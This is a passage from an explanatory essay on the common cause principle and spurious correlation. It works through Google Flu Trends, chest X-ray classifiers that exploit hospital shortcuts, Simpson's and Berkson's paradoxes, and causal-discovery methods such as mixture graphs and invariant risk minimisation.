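where I is the proportion of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the search's share of all searches, and logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)). They did this separately in nine regions, using 128 weeks per region between 2003 and 2007, and ranked the searches by how well they predicted weeks left out of the fit. Then they tried adding together different numbers of top-ranked searches. The top 45 worked best. The resulting model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the training weeks, and 0.97 in 42 later weeks that the team had kept aside.

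"High school basketball" was among the top 100 searches but not the final 45. Performance dropped steeply when Google's team added the 81st search, "oscar nominations". *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) criticises the team for using opinion to exclude searches, but the original paper describes an automatic cutoff, so the basketball search seems to have been excluded only because of its score.

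With 50 million candidates, some searches would have fitted well by chance. If the 128 weeks were independent draws, the best of 50 million unrelated searches would have a correlation of a little under 0.5 with flu in a given region. But flu changes slowly, which makes high chance correlations more likely. If each week's value, for both flu and searches, is 0.9 times the previous week's plus a random shock, 128 weeks contain only about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the best unrelated search would probably have a correlation above 0.9. Ginsberg and colleagues guarded against this by favouring searches that fitted in all nine regions, since few would do so by chance. This precaution does little to exclude searches that merely follow the season, because winter comes to all nine regions at once. Testing the model on a later year doesn't help much either, because those searches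 would follow the season that year too.

### The missed pandemic and the overestimates

In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, spread through the United States outside the usual flu season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures was 0.29 between late March and early August, compared with 0.91 before the pandemic. The correlation recovered to 0.92 in the autumn, but the estimates were still too low. Part of the problem was the choice of searches. Searches for flu complications and their symptoms, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 48% of the model's search volume, and searches for flu symptoms only 8%. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than the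 amount of flu would have suggested, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the illness.

Google introduced a new model in September 2009 that used about 160 searches and gave far more weight to flu symptoms. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, but Google had used data from those months to build the model. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the size of each outbreak as well as its timing. The last column below gives Google's estimate of all illness above the seasonal baseline, as a percentage of the CDC's figure.

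| US outbreak | Google model | Peak, CDC | Peak, Google | Google's total as % of CDC's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009 | updated | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| Winter 2012/13 | updated | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

Olson and colleagues found a high correlation for the spring wave (R² = 0.91), although the original model missed nearly all of the extra illness. They used a slightly different period from Cook and colleagues, who also left out two weeks of intense media coverage. But the main lesson is that correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are the right size. An estimate that rises by 0.1 points whenever the true figure rises by 3 is perfectly correlated with it but useless for planning hospital beds.

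Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. A forecast that used only the time of year and the CDC's delayed figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two forecasts reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained some useful information. Google abandoned the service in 2015. According to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025), a successor called ARGO produced accurate estimates by combining search data with past flu activity.

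### Is the season a common cause?

Basketball and flu don't cause each other on any scale that matters here. If the common cause principle is right, they must have a common cause, and the obvious candidate is the season, meaning the yearly cycle of sunlight and temperature. Flu spreads more easily in winter, and schools play basketball in winter because they can play it indoors. The season affects the two through largely different mechanisms, but Reichenbach required only a shared cause.

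We can test whether the season screens off basketball searches from flu because, unlike the exact year in Sober's table, the second week of January recurs every year. If Januaries with unusually many basketball searches didn't also have unusually high levels of flu, the season screens off one from the other. Google's training data covered only four winters, which is very few for such a test, but every winter adds another observation.

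Nobody can intervene on the season, but knowing that it is the common cause helps predict when the correlation will fail. Suppose that flu and a search term each consist of a yearly sine wave plus independent noise, and that the wave accounts for 80% of the variance in both. If the peaks coincide, the correlation is 0.8. If flu peaks d weeks later than usual, the correlation over a year becomes

0.8 × cos(2πd/52)

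According to Olson and colleagues, the spring wave of 2009 peaked 11 weeks after that winter's ordinary flu. If a year's only outbreak came that late, the correlation over that year would be 0.19.

The correlation between basketball searches and flu is misleading because both follow the season. Cancelling basketball games to reduce searches for them would have no noticeable effect on flu. More importantly for Google, which only wanted to predict flu, a search that merely follows the season adds no information beyond the date. Such a search is useless when flu departs from its usual pattern, which is when a surveillance system is most valuable. Google could have chosen searches better by subtracting the usual level for each week of the year from both the search and flu series, then comparing what was left.

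### Seasons, trends and changes in searching

A correlation due to a shared season needs a different remedy from one due to a shared trend. Differencing often removes a trend but not a season, because the weekly changes in flu and in basketball searches are also seasonal, tending to be positive as winter approaches and negative as it ends. A season also repeats, so the correlation it produces persists in the long-run frequencies, unlike the one between bread prices and sea levels.

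Neither remedy would have prevented the overestimates after 2011, which probably had another source. Flu causes people to search for "symptoms of flu", but the number of searches that each case produces can change. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors of Google Flu Trends. If α is close to 1 and each ill person makes twice as many searches, the model's estimate roughly doubles even though the number of ill people stays the same.

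This evidence is circumstantial, since Google never published the full list of searches in the model. Olson and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have changed how people searched. That could explain one winter of poor estimates, but it seems unlikely to explain two years of overestimates. Whatever the cause, the remedy was to refit the model regularly. Cook and colleagues described annual updates, but the 2009 version ran with little change until October 2013.

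### Adding time to the causal graph

A researcher who doesn't know which hidden conditions are changing can still record when each observation was made. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery from Nonstationary/Heterogeneous Data*, use this to recover causal graphs from data whose probabilities change. They add a variable C, the time of each observation, as a stand-in for every unmeasured condition that varies with time. (C can also be a label for the source of the data, such as a hospital.) Take weekly records of flu, flu searches and basketball searches, and suppose that only the season changes. The method then works as follows:

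1. Draw a line without an arrowhead between every pair of variables, including C.
2. Test whether each variable is independent of C, either alone or given some of the other variables, and delete the line if it is. Flu and basketball searches depend on the time of year whatever else we know, so their lines stay. Flu searches depend on it only through flu, so their line to C goes.
3. Test each remaining pair in the same way, but allow C among the known variables. Flu and basketball searches are independent given C, so that line goes. So does the line between the two kinds of search.
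4. Add arrowheads, treating C as if it were a cause. Flu searches are independent of C once we know flu, so flu is not a collider between them, and the arrow must run from flu to flu searches.

In the resulting graph, C causes flu, flu causes flu searches, and C separately causes basketball searches. Without C, the method would have left a false link between flu and basketball searches.

If Google then changes its search engine, flu searches will depend on C even when we know the level of flu, so their line to C will remain in step 2. That line shows that the process behind the searches has changed, but it also means we can no longer use step 4 to find the direction of the arrow between flu and flu searches. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing two ways of factoring the joint probability, p(flu) × p(searches | flu) and p(searches) × p(flu | searches). The amount of flu and the number of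 searches per ill person change for unrelated reasons, so the two factors in the first product should change independently. The factors in the second generally won't, because each depends on both the amount of flu and people's search habits. The method picks the direction in which the two factors' changes are less closely related. In simulations, it correctly identified the direction of one such arrow 93.2% of the time, though Zhang and colleagues call it a heuristic.

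They also tried the method on brain scans taken from one person on ten successive days. If links between regions with no anatomical connection count as errors, adding time reduced the error rate from 62.9% to 17.1%. They could not check how many real links the method missed.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that time is a cause, and they set aside the philosophical questions that their use of it raises. Their method assumes the causal Markov condition for a graph that includes the hidden changing conditions, so it can't serve as evidence for the common cause principle. It also assumes faithfulness and no causal cycles. Its most distinctive assumption, "pseudo causal sufficiency", is that every hidden common cause is a smooth function of C. A mild winter across the whole country would satisfy this, but a cold spell in a single region would not if the data pooled all nine regions. A news story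 that doubled flu searches for three days would probably be too abrupt.

The basic method also assumes that observations at different times are independent, and it leaves out delayed effects. This fits flu badly, because people catch it from those who caught it earlier. Zhang and colleagues think it would be natural to extend the method to delayed effects. They acknowledge that changing probabilities may make the independence tests less sensitive.

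Even if every assumption holds, the method describes only changes during the period the data cover. It might show that people's search habits changed in 2011, but not how they will change next year. If C is the week of the year, we can extrapolate to next January by assuming it will resemble previous Januaries, but a similar assumption about spring failed in 2009. COVID-19 caused a larger break of the same kind, and no date variable could have predicted its effect on hospital visits. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) trained models on visits from before COVID-19 and tested them on later visits without retraining. Errors increased considerably for every shift and patient group except the night shift.

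### How newer models fare on later data

Language models have the same problem, since they learn from old text and people use them on new text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measured the effect by training a separate small language model on each year of three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Each model was then tested on text from every other year and compared with the model trained on that year. Predictions got steadily worse as the gap between the years widened, and they were worse for text from after the training year than for text from before it.

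Some of the change came from how the text was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Google's changes to its search engine likewise altered the data without a corresponding change in the world. The experiment also can't measure how many learned associations stopped holding, because new names and topics would make later text harder to predict even if every old association still held.

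Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 openly available models on 12 sets of dated questions and tasks. Researchers usually average a model's scores over all years, but using only the latest year's score reduced the average error in predicting the next year's score by about a third. Performance doesn't always decline over time. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on citations in more recent scientific papers but better on questions about more recent news.

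The form of the questions can also affect whether scores fall. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on material spanning 26 months. It found a decline after the end of the training data with fill-in-the-blank questions about scientific papers, but none with questions that a language model had written from the same papers. A fall in scores on later questions is therefore weak evidence on its own that the world has changed.

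Forecasting models provide a cleaner test because they predict values that are not yet known. Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, collected forecasts of activity on 400 popular software projects before the outcomes existed. By 12 February 2026, four models pretrained on large collections of time series were in the lead. A rule that repeated the value from one seasonal cycle earlier, which predicts well only while the seasonal pattern lasts, made more accurate single-number forecasts than all five conventional statistical methods, although it estimated uncertainty very badly.

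Flu forecasting has become less fragile. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared 17 models on about twenty years of weekly CDC data from ten regions, training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones. For PatchTST, one of the better models, retraining after every 10 forecasting steps instead of every 200 reduced the mean squared error only from 0.439 to 0.422, or about 4%. A likely reason is that PatchTST predicts flu from recent flu, and how infections spread from one week to the next doesn't depend on the design of a search engine. Moving to new regions made more difference. PatchTST's error for one-week forecasts was 0.127 on later weeks from regions in its training data, but 0.166 on regions outside that data.

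## Chest X-rays pooled from several hospitals

Pooling data from different places can create correlations, just as pooling data from different times can. If two traits are independent within each of two groups, but both are more common in one group than in the other, they will be correlated when the groups are combined. The statistician Karl Pearson pointed this out in 1899, and Yule discussed it in 1903.

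Suppose that a disease and a small mark left by the scanner each appear in 80% of X-rays at hospital A and 20% at hospital B, and that they are independent within each hospital. They coincide in 64% of A's X-rays (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of B's (0.2 × 0.2). In a dataset with equal numbers from each hospital, the disease and the mark each appear in 50% of X-rays and coincide in 34%, compared with 25% under independence. By the formula for the theatre troupe, if a proportion q of the X-rays comes from A, the excess is

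q × (1 − q) × (difference in disease rates) × (difference in mark rates)

which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09 in this case.

A model that learned from the pooled data would estimate the probability of disease at 68% for X-rays with the mark and 32% for those without. At a third hospital, where every scanner leaves the mark and 5% of patients are ill, it would still estimate 68%. More X-rays from A and B in the same proportions would not help, because they would show the same correlation. The size of the correlation depends partly on q, which is up to whoever assembles the dataset.

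### Simpson's paradox

Pooling can also reverse a correlation. Suppose that each hospital contributes 100 patients:

| | Sick patients with the mark | Healthy patients with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 60 of 80 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hospital B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Both | 62 of 100 (62%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

The mark is more common among healthy patients in each hospital, but more common among sick patients in the pooled data. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Dong, Cai and Zhao's *Simpson’s Paradox Beyond Confounding* also applies the name to associations that disappear or emerge when the data are split, so the example of two independent traits also counts.

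Whether to split the data depends on the question. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and about 35% of the women. Within most departments there was no significant bias against women, and a few admitted women at a higher rate than men. In Judea Pearl's analysis, sex influences which department people apply to, and some departments are harder to get into. Comparing men and women within departments is the way to check whether admissions committees discriminated. The pooled figures measure the total effect of sex on admission, including its effect through the choice of department.

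Pearl attributes Simpson's paradox to confounding, in a broad sense that covers common causes, colliders and intermediate steps such as the choice of department. Dong and colleagues accept this for many cases but describe others without confounding. In these, the associations can arise by chance, as when gene frequencies drift in a small population, or because researchers combined unlike things into a single variable. They can also arise because the units of observation influence one another, as successive values of a nonstationary time series do. Dong and colleagues conclude that no single analysis covers every case. A causal graph can therefore resolve a reversal only if the associations have a causal source, as they usually do in pooled X-rays.

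### Pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays work at hospitals whose X-rays they weren't trained on. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The proportion labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without, which is 0.5 for guessing.

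A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was much lower on each training hospital alone, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of its apparent skill came from telling the hospitals apart. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one should therefore have an AUC of about 1/2 + (0.91 − 0.20)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861.

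The pooled data gave a misleading impression of the model's accuracy, but training on them may not have made the model worse. Models trained on data from Mount Sinai or the NIH alone had lower AUCs in Indiana (0.756 and 0.725, respectively) than the model trained on the pooled data. These comparisons are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

To isolate the effect of differing disease rates, Zech and colleagues assembled five training datasets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Each dataset had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

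| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This pattern matches what the pooling formula predicts. When disease rates are equal, the excess is zero, so recognising the hospital doesn't help predict pneumonia. In that case, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the difference in rates grew, the model scored higher at the training hospitals and lower elsewhere.

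It is very easy to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to show left and right, but cropping these out would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

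The problem was more extreme during the COVID-19 pandemic, because many developers took their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach by combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 NIH X-rays that predated the disease. Any systematic difference between the sources was therefore a perfect indicator of COVID-19. The model's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Training instead on the Spanish data, where positive and negative X-rays came from the same region but from separate collections, didn't help, and the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

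They also edited the images to find out what the model relied on. In one X-ray from a patient without COVID-19, they replaced the left/right marker with one from a positive image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. Replacing the marker is an intervention that changes the model's output without changing the patient's lungs.

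The models probably learned something about COVID-19 as well. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second network to make negative X-rays look positive, and it made the lungs more opaque, as the disease does. They also warn that a good result at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, so if COVID-19 were more common in men everywhere, a model could use sex to help predict the disease without detecting any signs of it.

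### Newer medical models

More recent models still have trouble with new hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of neural network on each of four public X-ray datasets. One network trained on Boston data had an AUC of 0.879 there and 0.501 on Stanford data, which is no better than guessing. Another trained on NIH data did almost as well on Spanish data (0.895) as on NIH data (0.913). Each network learned from only one dataset, so differences in disease rates between the datasets can't explain the failures. A network that had learned anything about lungs should do better than guessing, so a mismatch in how the datasets were processed or labelled may be partly responsible.

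*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) is the closest recent equivalent, for pooled data, to the experiment by Zech and colleagues. It tested large pretrained models on microscope slides of tissue. The models' accuracy generally fell as the correlation between medical centre and diagnosis in the data increased. Two models, CONCH and KEEP, remained accurate on a breast cancer dataset even when the correlation was strong. Models pretrained on both images and text carried less information about the medical centre than those pretrained on images alone.

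Chest X-ray models also carry information about where the images came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models by checking which X-rays each treated as similar. Their agreement depended more on the source of the X-rays and the view direction than on the medical findings. This doesn't prove that diagnoses based on these models are wrong, because a model can contain information about the hospital without relying on it for a diagnosis, as the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out.

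Removing information about the hospital is possible but doesn't always help. The review describes a method for tissue slides that reduced the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that suppressing hospital information improved pneumonia detection at new hospitals only in some cases. Pretraining on unlabelled X-rays from several hospitals was more useful, raising the AUC by about 0.095. The results are probably mixed because the hospital and scanner also reflect how ill patients are and why doctors referred them, so a model that discards information about the hospital may also lose some information about the patients.

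### Is the hospital a common cause?

The correlation between the disease and the scanner mark is a real dependence in the pooled data, so the common cause principle requires it to have a causal source. The hospital is usually not a common cause of both. It is a cause of the mark, since sending a patient to A instead of B changes the chance of a mark, but most people with pneumonia fall ill before they arrive.

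Zech and colleagues' description of their data suggests two other connections between the scanner marks and the pneumonia labels. First, most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Illness therefore influenced which scanner took the picture, and so which marks appeared on it. Second, the researchers' software labeled a Mount Sinai X-ray positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser standard than for the other hospitals. The hospital therefore influenced the labels the model learned from as well as the scanner marks, which makes it a common cause of both.

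For the rest, "hospital" is better understood as a name for many separate causes, which makes the principle harder to defend. Suppose hospital A bought its scanners because a salesman called, and has a high disease rate because it serves an elderly neighbourhood. The purchase explains the marks on its X-rays and the neighbourhood explains the disease rate, but neither explains both, and the purchase and the neighbourhood may have no common cause.

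The defender's best reply is that the pool contains thousands of X-rays but only two hospitals. Any two traits that differ between two hospitals will be perfectly correlated across them, either positively or negatively. That correlation is a coincidence and needs no causal explanation. It appears among thousands of X-rays only because each one comes from its hospital's scanner and one of its hospital's patients. The hospital therefore determines both the chance of a mark and the chance of disease, much as the year in Sober's table determines both the sea level and the bread price. If scanner type and disease rate were still correlated across several hundred hospitals, coincidence would be implausible, and we would be right to apply the principle and look for a cause, such as funding.

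The principle therefore holds whether we treat the hospital as one cause or as a name for many, but the choice matters for deployment. If hospital C was not in the dataset, we learn nothing about it from knowing that an X-ray comes from hospital A, but we do learn something from knowing the scanner model, the proportion of inpatients and the labelling standard, because C has these too.

The hospital also may not screen off the mark from the disease. At Mount Sinai, the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and the two used portable scanners from different manufacturers. The pooling formula gives an excess of about half a percentage point within Mount Sinai for a feature that appears on every inpatient X-ray and no emergency X-ray. This is small compared with the 6.6 points for a feature that perfectly separates Mount Sinai from the NIH, but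 it means the department must also be among the common causes, like the diner car in Arntzenius's example of the two commuters.

We can't run this test on the COVID-19 data, because every X-ray from one source was positive and every X-ray from the other was negative. Knowing the source tells us the label, so the source trivially screens off the marker from the disease, as the exact year does in Sober's table. DeGrave and colleagues point out that training a model to ignore the source can't work on such data, because the model would have to ignore the disease too.

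### When causation runs in opposite directions

The hospitals in the examples so far differ in how common things are, and a single causal graph can describe them all if it includes the hospital as a variable, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues. A single graph no longer works if X causes Y in one group and Y causes X in another. *Causal discovery with a mixture of DAGs* (Strobl, 2022) gives the example of two hormones. Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) makes the thyroid gland release another hormone, T4, which then suppresses TSH. A blood sample captures one moment of this cycle, so a dataset can combine samples taken when TSH was acting on T4 with samples taken when T4 was acting on TSH.

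A made-up example shows why this is a problem. X and Y are switches that are each on half the time. In group 1, Y copies X with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. In group 2, X copies Y in the same way. The switches agree in 90% of cases in both groups, so nobody could tell the groups apart from X and Y. Now combine equal numbers from each group and turn X on by hand. Y will be on in 90% of group 1 but only 50% of group 2, where X has no effect on it, which makes 70% overall. Turning Y on has the corresponding effect on X. The acyclic graphs make different predictions:

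| Graph | Y on after do(X = on) | X on after do(Y = on) |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 90% | 50% |
| Y → X | 50% | 90% |
| X ← Z → Y | 50% | 50% |
| True result for the pooled groups | 70% | 70% |

A graph with both an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause can give the correct 70% for Y, but it still predicts 50% for X. In any graph without cycles, X and Y can't cause each other, and intervening on a variable affects only what it causes. At least one of the two predictions must therefore be 50%. Adding the group as a variable doesn't help, because X and Y still can't cause each other.

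This is consistent with Reichenbach's principle, because in each case either X influenced Y or Y influenced X. But it refutes the stronger assumption people often make along with the principle that one acyclic graph produced the whole dataset.

Strobl combines the groups' graphs into a "mixture graph". We draw each group's graph separately, with its own copy of every variable, and then merge the copies of whatever distinguishes the groups, such as time or hospital. We then apply the d-separation test to all the copies of two variables at once. Strobl proved that if every path between one variable's copies and the other's is blocked, the two variables are independent in the pooled data. The proof corrects a wrong version of this result that Strobl published in 2019.

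Suppose, for example, that coughs and fevers are independent and each affects half of all patients. One hospital flags an X-ray as urgent if the patient has a cough, the other if the patient has a fever. Within each hospital, cough and fever are independent among flagged patients. In the pooled data, 75% of flagged patients have a cough, 75% have a fever, and 50% have both, compared with 56% under independence. The mixture graph accounts for this through the path

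cough → flag at hospital 1 ← hospital → flag at hospital 2 ← fever

Each copy of the flag is a collider, so knowing that a patient has a flag makes cough and fever dependent.

However, mixture graphs don't solve the problem of prediction. In the example of the two switches, let w be the proportion of cases from group 1. If we turn X on, Y will be on with probability 0.5 + 0.4w, and if we turn Y on, X will be on with probability 0.9 − 0.4w. The pooled data look the same for every w from 0 to 1, so we can't use them to determine which value of w gives the right predictions.

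Strobl's algorithm gets the additional information it needs from repeated measurements of the same subjects, since an effect can't come before its cause. It produces a summary graph that may contain cycles, such as TSH → T4 → TSH. It doesn't need to know how many groups there are, and it allows for hidden variables and selection, but the conditions that distinguish the groups, such as time and sex, must be independent of one another. In Strobl's experiments, it was better than earlier algorithms at finding which variables influence which. But the summary graph doesn't include proportions, so we couldn't learn from it alone that turning X on turns Y on in 70% of cases.

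### Invariant risk minimisation

Pooled data can also help separate useful correlations from misleading ones, as long as the dataset records where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pastures and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the correlation is unreliable. Machine-learning researchers commonly shuffle such sets of photographs together, which destroys this evidence.

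Their numerical example has a variable X₁ that causes Y, which in turn causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The training data come from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and the other with σ² = 20. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. If we use X₁ alone, its weight is 1 in both. A model trained on the pooled data would rely mainly on X₂, which predicts Y very well until something else changes X₂. Predicting Y from X₁ alone is less accurate in training but continues to work after such a change.

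Invariant risk minimisation searches for predictions of this stable kind. The model has two parts, a representation Φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier w that uses them. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over all training environments,

on condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in each of them.

For the usual measures of error, the condition means that the average Y for a given value of Φ is the same in every environment where that value of Φ occurs. The full problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty that grows as w gets further from the best classifier in each environment.

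Later work on invariant risk minimization was discouraging. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that even in a simple linear setting, the method can fail to discard misleading features unless there are more environments than misleading features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, compared it with other specialised methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They found that ordinary training on pooled data, when carefully tuned, did about as well as any of them across seven image datasets.

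Hospitals with different disease rates create a further difficulty. Suppose that a cloudy patch on the lung appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every hospital. If 80% of a hospital's patients are sick, a patient with the patch has a 97% chance of being sick, but if only 20% are sick, the chance is 69%. The patch is a real sign of the disease, yet it fails the condition because the probability of disease given the patch differs between hospitals, even though the disease produces the patch in the same way at each one.

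The condition can also be too easy to satisfy, because it compares environments only at values of Φ that occur in more than one of them. If Φ reveals which hospital an X-ray came from, no value occurs at two hospitals and there is nothing to compare. A model that combines signs of disease with each hospital's disease rate then meets the condition, provided the classifier can be any function of Φ. Since networks can identify the hospital from almost any X-ray, the method could accept the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found.

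A correlation can also be stable without being causal. In both groups in the example of the two switches, Y is on in 90% of cases where X is on, so the correlation passes the test. But in group 2, turning X on does nothing to Y. This difference would show up only if at least one environment included cases where something other than Y had set X.

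## Hospital patients and cars that will not start

A single hospital's records can contain a correlation that doesn't exist in the general population, because most healthy people are missing from them. The statistician Joseph Berkson gave the classic account of this problem, now known as Berkson's paradox, in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). He contrasted hospital records with laboratory experiments, in which researchers divide healthy animals into two groups and then treat one. By the time researchers study hospital records, diseases have already had their effects, including bringing people to hospital.

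Berkson's hypothetical example concerned whether gallbladder disease contributes to diabetes. As Kraus (1954) describes it in *The Use of Hospital Data In Studying the Association Between a Characteristic*, researchers compare the proportion of diabetes patients who have gallbladder disease with the proportion among patients at the same hospital who have refractive errors, such as short-sightedness. The proportions can differ even if the three conditions are independent in the population and each brings people to hospital independently of the others.

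Some made-up figures show how. Suppose that 10% of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes or poor eyesight. Gallbladder disease brings a person to hospital with probability 0.2, diabetes with probability 0.05, and a refractive error with probability 0.2. A diabetic without gallbladder disease then enters hospital with probability 0.05, and a diabetic with it enters with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24. Among the diabetics in hospital, the proportion with gallbladder disease is

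(0.1 × 0.24) / (0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 35%

The same calculation for patients with refractive errors gives 17%, so gallbladder disease would seem to promote diabetes. This apparent link arises because diabetes alone seldom brings anyone to this hospital, and many of the diabetics there came because of their gallbladders. If refractive errors brought people in with probability 0.02 instead, the 17% would become 55%, and gallbladder disease would seem to protect against diabetes.

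Results from real studies can reverse in the same way. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes two studies of malaria and salmonella among children in hospital. Both used the odds ratio, the odds of one condition among people with the other divided by the odds among people without the other. An odds ratio of 1 means the conditions are independent. When the comparison group was uninfected children, the odds ratio was 0.4, as if malaria protected against salmonella, but when it was children with other bacterial infections, the odds ratio was 1.9.

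### Which way selection pushes a correlation

For any two conditions A and B, let s be the proportion of each group that gets into the data. Then

odds ratio in the data = odds ratio in the population × [s(both) × s(neither)] / [s(A only) × s(B only)]

If A and B bring people to hospital independently, the fraction on the right is less than 1. Consistent with this, Peritz (1984) found in *Berkson's bias revisited* that the bias tends to lower the odds ratio among those selected and does not affect those not selected. Among all of a hospital's patients, two unrelated diseases therefore tend to look as if each protects against the other. Berkson's example produced a positive association only because of its special comparison group.

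The one well-known test on real data found the opposite. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) used household interviews with 2,784 people. Among them, respiratory disease and diseases of the bones and organs of movement were almost independent, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among the 257 who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06. It was higher because 29% of the people with both diseases had been in hospital, compared with 7% of those with only respiratory disease, 10% of those with only bone or movement disease, and 9% of those with neither. If the two diseases had affected the chance of being in hospital independently, the figure for people with both would have been about 8%. Either having both was much worse than having one, or chance played a large part, since the 29% is five people out of 17. A standard 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio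 of 4.06 runs from about 1.3 to 12.

The fraction in the formula equals 1 if only one of the two conditions affects who gets into the data. Kraus used this point to defend the evidence, mostly from hospitals, that smoking causes lung cancer. Smoking brings people to hospital only through the diseases it causes. Kraus imagined a population of a million in which 60% smoke, 1,000 have lung cancer, and smoking and lung cancer are unrelated. If half of the people with lung cancer and 0.5% of everyone else are in hospital, 60% of the hospital patients in each group will be smokers, as in the population.

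This defence requires a comparison group whose illnesses are unrelated to smoking. In another of Kraus's examples, smokers are 2.7 times as likely as non-smokers to have lung cancer, but smoking also contributes to the comparison group's illnesses. As a result, 80% of the lung cancer patients and 80.8% of the comparison group smoke, which hides the association completely. Catalog of Bias reports a 2003 study in which this may have happened. The study found very little association between smoking and bladder cancer among hospital patients, even though smoking increases the risk of bladder cancer. Patients with and without bladder cancer both smoked much more than the general population.

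### The garage

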